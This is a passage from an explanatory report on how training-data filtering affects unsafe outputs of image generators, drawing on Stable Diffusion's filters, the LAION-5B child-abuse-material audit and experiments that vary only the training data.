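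Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the filter removed so many pictures of people that users had trouble generating people. Version 2.1 followed within weeks. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the developers made it by training version 2 for another 55,000 steps on the strictly filtered data and then for 155,000 steps with the threshold set to 0.98. At that setting, the filter removes only images that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe.

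Stability AI does not report how much harmful material the looser filter let through. By the formula, if loosening a filter lowered the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% and the detection rate from 95% to 80%, the harmful share of the kept set would rise from 0.16% to 0.62%. Version 2.1's unconditional distribution probably reflects the looser data more than the strict data, because the looser data came last in training.

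Even the strict filter was incomplete. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that later studies still obtained sexually explicit images from version 2 models. The filter also did not target violence, so removing pornography would have left the share of violent images about the same or slightly higher.

### Child abuse material in LAION-5B

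In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. The audit reports many hundreds of instances of known child sexual abuse material. It relied partly on hashes, short codes computed from an image file. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so an auditor can find a match without looking at the picture.

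LAION withdrew the dataset when the report appeared. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel to compare the dataset with about 16 million hashes, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the audit had reported. Many of these links were probably dead by then, so LAION treats the number as an upper bound.

The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 in two versions. One removes about 1.1% of the original, using high detector scores together with suspicious keywords. The "research-safe" version removes about 3%, or 176 million images, and is meant to exclude most adult content.

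The 1,008 links were about one in 5.8 million, too few to noticeably change an overall percentage of harmful images. LAION's detector had already given most of the matching images very high scores, so a developer who filtered strictly by those scores would have excluded most of them. LAION nevertheless concludes that current filters are not reliable enough on their own and recommends also using hash lists, but these cover only images that someone has already found.

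Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible, and Runway had recently taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face.

### Comparing released models

Outsiders can rarely audit newer models this way. Ziv and Sharif remark in October 2026 that developers of image models usually don't disclose details of their training data. Friedrich and colleagues, whose first author works at Black Forest Labs, also call for more transparency about safety measures. Open datasets such as MONET are an exception, because anyone can run a different classifier on them. When a model's data is undisclosed, an outsider cannot fill in r, R or F and has to judge the filter from the pictures the model generates.

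*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models on harmful prompts. On average, a commercial moderation service classed 35.5% of the pictures as safe, with results ranging from 18.4% for Epic Realism, a model from the sharing site Civit AI, to 55.1% for Stable Diffusion 3. The models from Hugging Face, mostly developers' own releases, were generally safer than those from Civit AI.

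Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used more than 2,000 prompts that contained no forbidden words but could still lead to harmful pictures. They checked the results with two classifiers and report these shares of unsafe images:

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic | 9.0% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Violent | 14.6% | 15.3% | 17.3% |
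| Unsafe overall | 33.4% | 30.1% | 30.5% |

Yang and colleagues attribute Stable Diffusion XL's lower overall rate to cleaner training data. The pattern fits a filter aimed at pornography, since sexual images became rarer and violent ones did not. But the three models also differ in size, text encoder and training, and a model that produces more convincing images in general may also depict violence more convincingly.

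Friedrich and colleagues found the opposite trend over a longer period. Across 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe share rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. They consider this consistent with developers filtering sexual content and little else. Such filtering may explain why a newer model did best in Schneider and Hagendorff's test, where 30 of the 40 general prompts asked for nudity or sex. All three comparisons used text prompts, and the models compared differ in more than their training data, so the results are only indirect evidence about what an empty prompt produces.

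### Experiments that vary only the data

Friedrich and colleagues avoided these differences, since their seven models varied only in the training data. On their mostly adversarial test, the four large collections of about 8 million images gave these results:

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Chance doesn't explain the increase. Over five training runs each, the 0% collection averaged 17.7% and the 1.2% collection averaged 21.8%.

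The rate of unsafe pictures the model produced depended on the share of unsafe images in the training collection, not their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of the model's pictures were unsafe when the collection held 7.9 million images, and 26.2% when it held one million. Training twice as long on a collection with 0.6% unsafe images doubled the number of times the model saw them, but the rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The averaging identity for the unconditional distribution also predicts this, because it contains only proportions.

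Friedrich and colleagues summarise their results with a curve. With p for the unsafe percentage of the training images and q for that of the generated ones,

q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fraction is 0 at p = 0 and close to 1 for heavily contaminated data. It is one half at p = 1.2, so the 1.2% contamination in the original collection already produces half of the effect of unsafe training data.

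The filter in the earlier example reduces p from 3 to 0.16. The curve predicts that this would lower q by a little over a quarter, from about 24.5% to 17.5%. An ideal model's unconditional rate would fall by 95%, from 3% to 0.16%. Curation may thus work much better for empty prompts than tests with adversarial prompts suggest. Unlike an adversarial prompt, an empty prompt doesn't describe a harmful picture for the model to try to assemble.

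Some types of unsafe images influenced the output more than others. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original collection, but their share of the generated pictures rose by just 0.8 points between the 0% and 9.6% collections. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, and its share of the generated pictures rose by 2.4 points. For prompted generation, a developer with a limited budget should therefore filter nudity first. Unconditional samples should follow the proportions in the data more closely, so weapons might matter more there.

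### Harmful pictures from harmless parts

The main objection to relying on curation is the 16.6% at the top of the table, which came from a model whose training images LlavaGuard had all judged safe. To check whether harmful images that LlavaGuard missed were responsible, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four classifiers all judged safe, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Replacing their synthetic training images with real photographs that LlavaGuard judged safe raised the rate to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful image.

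This is especially serious for child abuse material, because a model trained on both images of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them. Fortune (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told users the company had to choose between preventing pictures of children and preventing pornography. The company chose to exclude pornography from Stable Diffusion 2.

Creţu and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without images of children filtered out of the training data, keeping everything else the same. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. Filtering made the combination harder to produce but did not prevent it.

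Imperfect detection was part of the reason. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 ways of finding images of children, and the best found 94% of them. On one dataset of 2.3 million images, that method removed 27% of the pictures and still left about 9,800 that showed children. By their estimates, the share of such pictures fell from about 7% to 0.6%. A filter that removed every image containing one component of the harmful content should do better. Nichol and colleagues trained a version of GLIDE without pictures of people and could not get it to draw people, but few users would want such a model.

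The objection that a model can generate harmful combinations absent from its training data is weaker when the prompt is empty. A model that reproduced the training distribution perfectly would never generate such a combination. Real models generalise beyond their data, so an unconditional sample could contain one by accident, but no text steers the model toward it.

### Fine-tuning after the filter

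Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can add a concept that the original training data never contained, and they conclude that filtering gives no protection once the weights are public. According to The Decoder, Mostaque similarly told users who protested against the filter in Stable Diffusion 2 that they could fine-tune the model on adult content themselves.

Fine-tuning a model is a deliberate choice, and it doesn't weaken the protection for someone who leaves the prompt blank in the original model. But many people download a version that somebody else has fine-tuned, and the poor results from Civit AI suggest that they may get much less protection.

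Ordinary fine-tuning can also unintentionally erode the benefit. Fine-tuning on attractive, safe pictures made both Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest model and the 9.6% model less safe, but the effect on the cleanest model was stronger. The gap between the two narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9, so about 70% of the advantage survived. Fine-tuning can separately damage the unconditional prediction, so a developer would have to sample the final model without a prompt to know what it generates in that case.

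### The price of starting again

Curation works only if the developer trains on the cleaned data, and training a large model takes a lot of compute. Stability AI reports that the first version of Stable Diffusion took 200,000 hours on A100 processors. Concept erasure needs far less compute for an existing model, but most erasure methods don't train the unconditional prediction.

For a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, filtering is the only extra work. Friedrich and colleagues needed about 370 processor-hours to label 7.9 million images with LlavaGuard. Creţu and colleagues used eight A100 processors for nine days on 34.3 million images. Both come to roughly 50 processor-hours per million images. At that rate, labelling all of LAION-5B would take nearly 300,000 processor-hours, more than training the first Stable Diffusion took. A small classifier that reuses existing CLIP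 vectors needs far less computation, and a developer could reserve the slower model for doubtful images.

### Who disappears from the data

Filters also remove legitimate pictures, and standard quality measures may not show the loss. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, filtering did not measurably change FID, how well pictures matched their prompts, or a score that predicts human preferences. These measures average over many subjects, so a model can keep its scores while drawing some people less often.

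Creţu and colleagues found changes when they looked at individual subjects. Models trained without images of children were less likely to generate young women for the prompts "woman" and "mother". On a dataset of pictures with faces, the filter also made playgrounds harder to generate, probably because most of the playground pictures included children. Unconditional samples would also show fewer playgrounds and young women, but nobody would notice from a single picture.

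Reweighting can correct a shift among the pictures that remain after filtering, but it cannot restore a subject that the filter removed completely. Developers have also responded by filtering less. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the company loosened its filters to get more training data and to reduce the bias against images of women. If the looser filters also miss more harmful images, the model will produce them more often from an empty prompt.
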